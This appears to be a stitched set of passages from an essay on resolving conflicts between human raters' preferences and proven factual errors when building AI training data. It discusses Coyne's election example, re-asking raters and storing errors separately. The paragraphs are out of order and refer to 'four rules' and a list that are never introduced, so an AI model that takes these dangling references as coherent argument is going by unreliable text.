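Authority matters most for political questions. Coyne gives the example of whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The question has a factual answer, but Coyne argues that deciding whether to give it needs democratic input. Suppose a representative group of raters prefers a response that names the winner but gives the wrong margin of victory. Proving that the margin is wrong doesn't show that the model should have refused. The developer should correct the number and keep the group's decision to answer.

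Most comparisons involve several of these questions. Raters who prefer response A for its explanation are judging style, while the list [1,2,2,2,3] proves a fact about its code. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements on each aspect, with a process suited to each. Coyne acknowledges that this leaves open how much each aspect should count when they conflict, and the four rules are different answers to that question.

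The developer can also show raters the accepted demonstrations and ask them to choose again. A rater who hadn't noticed that A mishandles repeats may switch to B. If the rater knows about the error and still prefers A, the developer has less reason to overrule that preference, unless the error could do real harm. Asking again would also help distinguish between the two explanations of Hosking and colleagues' results.

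Asking raters again takes time, and they may overreact to an error just pointed out to them. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, people rated responses that belonged to a different request as less factual as well as less relevant, although the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the request. Learning of one fault may likewise make raters think worse of the rest of a response. The developer can limit this by showing them the proven errors in both responses together, with the adjudicator's view of how serious each one is.

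Whichever rule the developer chooses, it should store the proven errors, their severity and the raters' preferences separately. It could then let any wrong dose decide a comparison for a medical chatbot and ignore wrong dates for a tool that writes stories, without having raters label anything again. Freitag and colleagues similarly argue for marking individual errors in translations, because the same list of errors can produce different scores for different uses.
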